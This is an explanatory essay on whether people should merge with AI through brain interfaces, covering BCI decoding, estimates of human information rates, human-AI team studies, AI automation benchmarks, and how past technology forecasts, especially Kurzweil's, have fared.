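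Gorenshtein, Omar, Jia and colleagues tried to measure the model's share in a medRxiv preprint from August 2026, summarized in Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026). They studied P300 spellers, in which the user looks at a grid of letters that flash in turn. About 300 milliseconds after the user's chosen letter flashes, the brain produces a characteristic response that scalp electrodes can detect.

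Such a speller can combine the brain signal with a language model's expectation by using Bayes' rule:

P(letter | signal, text so far) ∝ P(signal | letter) × P(letter | text so far).

The first factor on the right comes from the brain and the second from the language model. Suppose a user has spelled "th" and the brain signal favors F over E by two to one. If the language model assigns E twenty times the probability of F, the combined odds favor E by ten to one. The language model helps if the user wanted "the," but not if they wanted an unusual name.

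The researchers re-decoded 3,373 selections by 47 people with ALS, using 25 language models that ranged from simple letter statistics to a neural network with 46.7 billion parameters. On average, the language model accounted for 8.6% of the shift toward the final answer and the brain signal for 91.4%. The language model's median share was 2.9%, so a minority of cases pulled up the average. In 4.4% of selections, the two together produced the right letter where the brain signal alone would have missed it.

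Yesil Science warns that high accuracy may come more from the algorithm's predictions than from the user's neural control. These figures are evidence of the opposite, at least for this kind of speller. But they probably understate the model's role in other systems. A P300 speller can flash the letters many times before selecting one, which gives it strong evidence for each selection, while a speech decoder has to interpret fast, overlapping sounds. The analysis also looked at single letters. If a user picks three letters and the software completes a nine-letter word, the software has supplied two thirds of the text, even if the user's brain determined every selection.

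The clearest way to separate the language model's contribution from that of the brain recordings is to report how well the model does alone. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) does this and also tests different written instructions for the model. Telling the model that the sentences came from patients communicating their needs gave better results than giving it a general description of English. The brain recordings were the same, so the improvement came from the model guessing better what people were likely to say.

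Some of the decline in error rates comes from progress in AI, which also improves autocomplete on a phone. A falling error rate therefore can't by itself show that machines are connecting more closely to the brain.

### Do people have more to say than their fingers can carry?

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a "high-bandwidth interface to the brain," because communicating through fingers is too slow for people to live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reply that fingers don't slow communication much. They estimate that human behavior carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion.

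Meister explained the measure to The Transmitter as "how many binary decisions you can make in a second." It counts only differences that affect the task. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same.

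They also looked for tasks in which movement couldn't be what slows people down. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one takes 65 bits. A record holder did it in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, without having to make the solving moves yet. Other activities give broadly similar results:

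| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Writing by hand through an implant, 2021 | 1.5 |
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 |
| Speaking through an implant at 62 to 78 words a minute | 5 to 7, before allowing for errors |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speech, counted by its sounds | 39 |

The figure for speaking through an implant uses Zheng and Meister's rate of one bit per character. Their "10 bits" is a rough estimate that depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Even the highest rates in the table are far below that of an ordinary internet connection.

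If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster output link would do little for a healthy person. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces about 3 bits per second and could roughly quadruple that by speaking to a phone. The two researchers predict that Musk, with an implant, would communicate at about 10 bits per second and could do as well with a telephone. An implant could still let people dictate silently on a train, but a good headset might do that too.

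In *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, Paradromics, which sells high-bandwidth implants, disputes the estimate. It calculates that controlling the body's joints takes about 465 bits per second: 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10). This figure overstates how much people decide, because it treats every joint as independent in every tenth of a second, whereas a walking person's joints move together in a familiar pattern. The company's better argument is that people want experiences as well as completed tasks. A spoken description of the Grand Canyon may carry all the information a visitor needs, but few people would accept it in place of the view.

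The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei made a similar distinction in The New York Times (2024). He said counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate," but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight." The case for high bandwidth is therefore strong for restoring movement and sight but weak for speeding up deliberate communication.

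Jiang accepts much of the estimate, with two qualifications. First, an interface may need to record far more than 10 bits per second to recover 10 useful ones reliably, because the useful signal is spread across many noisy neurons. More electrodes can therefore make an interface more accurate without making its user much faster. Second, every measurement so far comes from people using their natural bodies, so there might be a faster, unmeasured inner stream of plans or meanings. Jiang doubts that an interface could simply transmit it, because a person still has to choose which of many half-formed thoughts to express. A decoder that sent out every word a person considered would be faster, but much of the output wouldn't be what they meant to say.

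Jiang argues that a device can't simply load a skill such as playing the piano into the brain. The skill depends on the player's own hands, muscles and senses, so a pattern copied from another pianist's brain wouldn't match them. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

The 10-bit estimate weakens Musk's reason for merging more than Kurzweil's. Musk wants people to communicate with AI faster. Kurzweil wants the cloud to act as extra neocortex, and parts of the brain exchange far more information than a person expresses in behavior. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate they estimate for a person's behavior.

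But such shared thinking would probably need a much larger connection than any existing implant provides. The main nerve bundle connecting the two halves of the brain has roughly 200 million fibers, about 200,000 times as many as the first human Neuralink implants had channels. Closing that gap would take between seventeen and eighteen doublings, or about 23 years at Kurzweil's rate for computing, about 90 years at the faster rate for electrode recordings, and about 130 years at the rate Stevenson and Kording found.

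A useful link might need far fewer channels, because brains can learn to use crude signals. Cochlear implants have at most a couple of dozen electrodes, in place of some 30,000 nerve fibers, and many deaf people can understand speech with them. But these implants restore a sense the brain already has circuits for, while using a computer as additional cortex would be new to it.

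## Does more capable AI give people more reason to merge with it, or less?

More capable AI gives people more reason to use it. It may also give them a reason to connect their brains to it, depending on what a person would still add once the AI can do most of the work.

### The arguments for joining

The most common argument is that people must merge with AI to keep up with it or stay in control of it. It has four premises:

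1. AI will become far more capable than any unaided person.
2. People who fall far behind will lose influence over their own future.
3. Joining with AI would let them keep pace.
4. Nothing easier would protect them as well.

Musk bases the third premise on bandwidth. But if Zheng and Meister are right about how little information deliberate behavior carries, a faster link wouldn't be enough unless it also sped up the person's thinking.

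Altman's warning of a conflict between two species supports the second premise, and he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. But a team depends on its members caring about each other, and electrodes are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A closer link might also weaken a person's control, since Altman says he already has "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do" when they reach him only through a screen.

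In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that augmenting our brains is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with everything AI will produce. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then of a company of a hundred or a thousand. Yet he thinks non-invasive devices, or even a better user interface, may be enough. He also compares the future user to a chief executive, and chief executives already direct thousands of people by talking and writing.

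Ball has another argument, more specific to brain links. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't easily put it into words. If AI lacks this knowledge and a brain link could supply it, both sides would gain, which would be a good reason to link, at least until AI could learn the same things by watching people work.

Kurzweil doesn't think there has to be a race between people and AI, because people connected to the cloud would improve along with it. He expects people to enhance their cognition "quickly enough to adapt." His argument assumes that the virtual neurons in the cloud would work as part of the person's mind and that the person would stay in charge of the combined system. By his figures, the biological part would eventually supply less than a millionth of the computing power. It could still set the goals, but a person can also give an AI goals by speaking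 to it, without merging.

### Chalmers's four options

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers asks what place people would have in a world with AI far more intelligent than they are. He sees four options:

- Extinction.
- Isolation, in which people survive but have little or no contact with the AI.
- Inferiority, in which people share a world with the AI as its inferiors.
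- Integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by moving their minds to computers and enhancing them there.

Chalmers chooses integration because he finds fault with the other three options. Extinction is obviously bad for us. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because the AI would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and being inferior could make human lives much less significant. He grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the AI valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be the AI's peer.

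This argument is about which outcome people should prefer. It doesn't show that integration is likely, since being worse doesn't make the other outcomes less probable. People could also reasonably rank the outcomes differently, since someone content to live well under a benevolent AI wouldn't need a new brain.

People might also need AI's help to integrate with it. Chalmers suggests that superintelligent systems might enhance people because their designers made them value doing so. In that case, people would first have to learn how to give AI good values, and success would also make it safer for them to remain less capable than AI.

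His version of integration goes further than Kurzweil's cloud link. He writes that to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely." One method he describes is like Moravec's, except that tiny devices replace the brain one neuron at a time instead of layer by layer.

Whether anyone should want to move completely to a computer depends on whether they would survive it. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. If they are right, the move would amount to death. Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on a system's organization, whatever the system is made of.

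He argues for this by imagining a gradual replacement in which each new part does exactly what the old one did. If the final system weren't conscious, consciousness would have to disappear along the way. It might vanish when a single tiny part was replaced, which he thinks extremely unlikely, or fade while the person kept behaving normally and believing nothing had changed, which he also finds implausible. He concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout. The argument depends on artificial parts being able to copy everything relevant that neurons do, and it doesn't settle whether the resulting mind would be the same person.

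### The argument for leaving the work to AI

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Capable AI understands ordinary language and can work alone for long periods, so a person needs to supply only goals and occasional corrections.
2. Speech and text carry these well enough.
3. Once AI does a task better than a person, involving the person adds mistakes or delay.
4. People won't have enough other reasons to want a brain link.

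If all four hold, a brain link becomes less useful as AI improves. Kurzweil provides some support for the first two. He writes that large language models turn ordinary instructions into computer code, "dramatically reducing the barrier between humans and machines." He treats this as progress toward merger, but if people can get machines to do what they want by using words, they have less need for surgery to link their brains to them.

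The cost of delay is easy to calculate. Suppose a person must do a fraction h of a job, and AI does the rest s times as fast as a person would. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the person does 10% of the job and the AI does the rest a hundred times as fast as a person would, the job gets about nine times faster. The person's part then takes about 92% of the new total time. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the job only ten times faster.

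Faster AI therefore makes the person the bottleneck, which creates a reason for enhancement. If a brain link doubled the person's speed, the job would go from nine times faster to about seventeen times faster. But if the AI could also do the person's part, at the same speed as the rest, the job would be a hundred times faster without surgery. So the case for enhancement is strongest for work that AI can't do, or that people don't want it to do without them.

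### Do people improve on what AI does alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in results with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

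People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger partner (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Teams also did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that involved choosing between options (−0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something (0.19), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

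One set of experiments in the analysis shows how this can happen. In each, participants saw the AI's prediction before giving their own answer.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

A person helps by correcting the AI's mistakes and does harm by overruling its right answers. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by four in every hundred cases with hotel reviews, but helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by seventeen in every hundred with birds. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

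The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve its answers. If the AI gets 98 out of 100 answers right, a person can correct at most two. Someone who caught both mistakes but wrongly overruled the AI three times would lower the total to 97.

Most of these experiments used older systems that classify things, and Margondai and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to current AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results.

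| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same in an almost entirely new set of studies. But only 171 of the newer results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the last figure is less certain than the total of 1,955 might suggest. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they test. The researchers checked only thirty papers at each stage of the agents' work.

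Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This may partly reflect other differences between the studies, but it makes sense that people add most when they do the parts they do better than the AI.

In some experiments, people working with an AI outperform the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found this with GPT-4o. Its help raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a person would probably find it harder to improve on the best models of late 2026.

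None of this research tested a brain link, so Kurzweil could fairly reply that a person reading an AI's suggestions is nothing like a person with a larger neocortex. A link might save the time spent reading and typing. But many of the losses seem to come from people misjudging when to trust the AI, and faster communication wouldn't fix that unless the link also improved their judgment.

### What happened to human-computer chess teams

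Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that went on to surpass them. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the computers had canceled out his advantage in calculation.

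In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the machines. They contributed by deciding which positions needed a closer look and comparing the programs' advice.

The programs kept improving. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and within hours it was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time. Top programs now have ratings of around 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. The two come from separate rating systems, so the comparison is only rough. But with a gap of 700 points, the standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

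1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017,

or fewer than two points in a hundred games. Someone that far behind will rarely find a mistake to correct. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, almost all top-level games now end in draws. A skilled person may still help by choosing openings or deciding what the computer should analyze, but has little room to make a difference.

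In chess, adding a person made a machine stronger for some years, and then the benefit mostly disappeared. Other work may take much longer to follow this course, or may never follow it. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice against itself millions of times. A company deciding what to sell or a patient choosing a treatment has no such clear measure of success, and the decision depends partly on what the people involved want.

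### How much paid work can AI do alone?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work AI can do without a human partner. It uses 240 projects that professionals had completed in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took the professionals 29 hours on average, although half took under 12.

An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, then attempts the whole project. Human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

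In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The success rate therefore rose sixteenfold in about thirteen months. Some of the rise probably comes from better software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety had also improved the tools its agents used.

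These results support the idea that AI can replace people on a growing share of tasks, but they cover work that suits AI fairly well. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

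The index also doesn't test whether a person could improve the projects that the AI completes successfully. People still have plenty to add to the 59% of projects that the best model fails, but they can do this by giving better instructions or fixing the result on a screen. Even this large role therefore doesn't create much need for a brain link.

### Could AI solve the biological problems?

Capable AI could also make merger easier by speeding up the neuroscience and engineering that a brain link needs, and AI is already speeding up at least one kind of research. People might then accept a link they would refuse today, because it would be safer and do more. This is the best reply to the argument for leaving the work to AI.

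METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up.

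Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away.

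AI research is an unusually easy field for AI to speed up, because an agent can change some code, run it and often get a score within hours. METR says the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of public models, which included tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which experiment to run on a brain takes the same kind of judgment, and the results take much longer to arrive.

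There is some direct evidence that AI can help with neuroscience research. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave language models and human experts pairs of summaries of neuroscience studies, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real result 81% of the time and the experts 63%. An AI that predicts results this well could help researchers avoid unpromising experiments, though someone would still have to run the promising ones.

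AI also helped the FlyWire project produce a map, published in 2024, of all the roughly 139,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Software traced the neurons through microscope images, and people then spent about thirty person-years correcting its errors. Better AI could do much of that correction. But the human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a map made from dead tissue doesn't show how to connect a device safely to a living brain.

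Trials are harder to speed up than design and analysis. Suppose a new brain implant takes twelve years to develop, with four years of design and analysis and eight years of trials in animals and people. If AI made design and analysis ten times faster, development would still take 8.4 years. Even if they took no time at all, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast, an example of Amdahl's law.

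AI would help far more if it reduced the number of attempts. If engineers needed three twelve-year rounds to get an implant right, the work would take 36 years. An AI that got the design right the first time could cut that to 8.4 years. To do so, it would have to predict how brain tissue reacts to a device over many years, which it would have to learn largely from the slow trials it was meant to replace. It might learn some of this sooner from simulations and animal data.

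Physical work could be another limit. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take forty years to reach 10%. These figures suggest that automated surgery and lab work may not become cheap as quickly as automated thinking, though they aren't specific to operating theaters or laboratories, and rapid AI progress could break the price trend.

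If AI became capable enough to design a safe, powerful link to the cortex, it could probably also do most of the work people had wanted the link for. The progress that made merging easier would therefore also reduce the practical need for it.

Some people would still want to merge with AI even if it could solve their problems for them, because they want to understand the solutions themselves. An assistant, however good, can only partly help someone follow a proof or think faster. Millions of people still play chess although a phone can beat all of them, so people can want to think for themselves when machines do it better. But chess players mostly use computers for training and ban them during games, because they want to win with the brains they already have.

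## How have earlier forecasts of this kind turned out?

Forecasts based on computing trends have been more accurate about what machines would do than about how people would use them. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, and several groups have graded them.

### Who graded Kurzweil, and how

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called the 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. The 86% success rate that his admirers often quote counts both these 12 and the 115 as correct.

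Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organized an independent check on the forum LessWrong. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives his results for 172 statements from the same book. Nine volunteers graded as many as they could on a five-point scale from true to false, making 531 judgments. Volunteers on another website, Youtopia, separately graded all but one of the statements. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 graders and 105 statements about 2019.

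| Who graded | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's second group | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' figures are shares of all their judgments, and the remaining judgments were undecided. Other critics have been harsher. In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the programmer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate.

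Predictions that came true late don't explain the gap between Kurzweil's score for himself and the volunteers' score. In a companion post also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong told the volunteers to give the 2009 predictions until 2011 to come true. Even if the 12 "essentially correct" predictions were counted as wrong, Kurzweil's score for himself would be 78%.

The graders differed mainly in how they read the words. Armstrong told his volunteers to take each statement as a reader in 1999 would have understood it, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil read his own predictions far more generously. He had written that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry," and he marked this correct partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He cited, among other examples, a range of jackets, vests and pants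 with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

A forecast's score also depends on how graders divide the text into statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The intelligent roads never arrived, so the prediction is half right if graded as two statements and wrong if graded as one.

A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might not know how far the latest technology had spread, while Kurzweil might overestimate its spread. Both are plausible, but the volunteers' reading is better for judging a forecast about the public, because a prediction that something will be common is not very informative if a few products can make it true.

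None of these scores measures how hard the predictions were. The prediction for 2019 that graders found most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment." The drop in scores between 2009 and 2019 may be smaller than it looks, because the second group of graders followed stricter rules on timing. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* counted a prediction as true only if it was true in 2019 itself.

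### Computers, software and bodies

The table below groups ten hand-picked predictions by subject, which is more useful here than an overall score. Neither Kurzweil nor the graders used these three groups, and so small a selection can illustrate a pattern but not prove it. Kurzweil's verdicts are from 2010, so he gave none on his predictions for 2019.

| Prediction | Year | Kurzweil's verdict | What happened |
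|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | | | |
| "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second" | 2009 | Correct | True at peak speed, with a good graphics card |
| "Supercomputers match at least the hardware capacity of the human brain" | 2009 | Essentially correct | About three years late, by his estimate of the brain |
| A $4,000 computer matches a human brain | 2019 | | False, and about ten years late at his current pace |
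| **Software ability** | | | |
| "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" | 2009 | Partially correct | False: most people still typed |
| Translating telephones are "commonly used for many language pairs" | 2009 | Essentially correct | The first popular phone apps had just appeared; common use took years longer |
| "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" | 2019 | | Right about neural networks, wrong about genetic algorithms |
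| **Devices in or on the body** | | | |
| Personal computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" | 2009 | Correct | False, unless pockets count |
| Glasses with a tiny laser project images onto the retina | 2009 | Correct | A few military and specialist products |
| "Walking machines" let paraplegic people "walk and climb stairs" | 2009 | Correct | His main example was a wheelchair that climbs stairs |
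| A simulated sense of touch is "widely available and fully convincing" | 2019 | | False, by a unanimous verdict |

The forecasts of computing power have the clearest results, and those for later dates are less accurate. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, and his 1999 book predicted that $4,000 would buy that much computing power by 2019. By his 2024 figure of 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, $4,000 in 1999 money (about $7,300 in 2023) bought only a twentieth of that. At one doubling every sixteen months, it would buy the full amount around 2029. The book also predicted that $1,000 would match a thousand brains by 2029. At the same rate, that would happen around 2045.

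The delay grows from almost nothing to ten years and then to sixteen because Kurzweil expected doubling times to keep shrinking. He extrapolated the trend without asking what was causing it. Luu writes that chip engineers at the time widely expected the unusually fast progress to be temporary, and that undergraduate classes taught this.

Kurzweil's software forecasts were often early, but several have since come true. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results noted that live captions and translation in ordinary conversation had become practical only in the previous few years, and that few people in 1999 would have predicted them from the methods then in use. The commenter thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software.

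Predictions about the body and the senses were the least accurate. All five statements that Armstrong's second group unanimously judged false were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and simulated touch. According to the MIT Alumni Association, Kurzweil also told an audience that by 2010 computers would write images directly to the retina and provide "full-immersion virtual reality."

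Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy were wrong because he overstated how fast it was already rising. He wrote in 2001 that it was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual growth at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil also predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019, when the American figure was about 79.

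Some predictions failed even though the technology was ready. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019. Video calls had been good enough for years, but people mostly preferred to meet in person. In 2020 the pandemic, which no one could have predicted from computing prices, made remote meetings and classes normal for a while.

### The date for human-level AI

Kurzweil deserves more credit for his best-known forecast, that AI would reach human level by 2029. When he made it in 1999, many experts thought his date was decades or centuries too early. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

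Even researchers who worked on human-level AI expected it later. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a survey of participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was 2040.

Kurzweil's date now falls well within the range that leading researchers give. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thinks "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, is more likely than not before 2028. He provisionally puts the chance at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

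Others expect a longer wait, at least for more demanding milestones. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Kurzweil's date has held up better than his reasoning for it. He told Science Friday that he had worked out when computers would reach "about a trillion calculations per second," which he thought would match a person. He presumably meant a trillion for a dollar, since by his own scoring a $1,000 computer had reached a trillion in 2009. At his current pace, a dollar will buy that much around 2027. But the 1999 book put the brain's capacity 20,000 times higher than a trillion, so the date stayed the same even though the estimate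 it was supposed to be based on changed greatly.

Kurzweil's forecast about people in the same book looks much worse. *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that he expected most people to have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory, thinking and creativity. With three years of the decade left, no company sells an implant that enhances a healthy person. His current timetable puts the nearest equivalent, the link between the neocortex and the cloud, in the 2030s.

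Kurzweil's date for full merger, by contrast, moved earlier. In 1999 he described a world with no clear distinction between humans and computers by 2099, and six years later he gave 2045 for the Singularity. His forecast of human-level AI stayed at 2029 throughout, but that is little reason to trust his dates for implants and merger.

### What older forecasts got right and wrong

Kurzweil is one forecaster with an unusual method, but earlier forecasts show a similar split. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts graded the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) and judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The success rate was about 80% for computers and communication,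 well above the rate for any other field.

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), the experts gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap, high-capacity communication and of computers throughout business, and their lowest to forecasts of human hibernation, missile defense and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list, but only about 45% came true, so they seem to have been badly overconfident. Muehlhauser notes that nobody asked other experts at the time to judge the same list, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries.

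The economist John Kay reached a similar conclusion about the pair's work in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicine and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred. Only in electronics would they have expected too little. Kay suggests that the success of electronics may have misled people about how fast everything else was changing. Kurzweil risks the same mistake because he uses the pace of progress in computing to predict the pace of progress in brain devices.

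Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in those years. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Specialists did no better in their own fields than other people did.

A forecast of a machine's effects can't be more likely to come true than a forecast of the machine alone, because it also requires people to respond in the predicted way. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) recounts what the historian Jill Lepore found in a 1968 book of predictions about 2018. Inventors had built most of the expected machines, but most of these had consequences "wildly different" from the predicted ones.

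People can also take to a technology much faster than experts expect. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that forecasts are usually too optimistic, but cites mobile phones and computers as exceptions. Their success surprised even some of the people who developed and promoted them. The record is therefore a reason to be very uncertain about whether people will adopt or reject brain interfaces.

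### The end of work by 2000

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier used a 1966 Time essay against Kurzweil. By his account, the essay predicted that by 2000 no one in America would work for a living and every citizen would receive a comfortable income in the mail. The prediction failed even though the trend behind it continued, which makes it a useful test.

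The original, Time's *The Futurists*, is more cautious. It reported one estimate that only 10% of the population would be working, and that the rest would "have to be paid to be idle." It said everyone in the United States would in effect be "independently wealthy." One estimate was that, with government benefits, even families who didn't work would have $30,000 to $40,000 a year in 1966 dollars.

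The outcome was still very different. The share of Americans who worked rose from 40% in 1966, by Time's count, to nearly half in 2000. The promised income would have been worth about $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000, when the median income of all American households, including working ones, was about $42,000.

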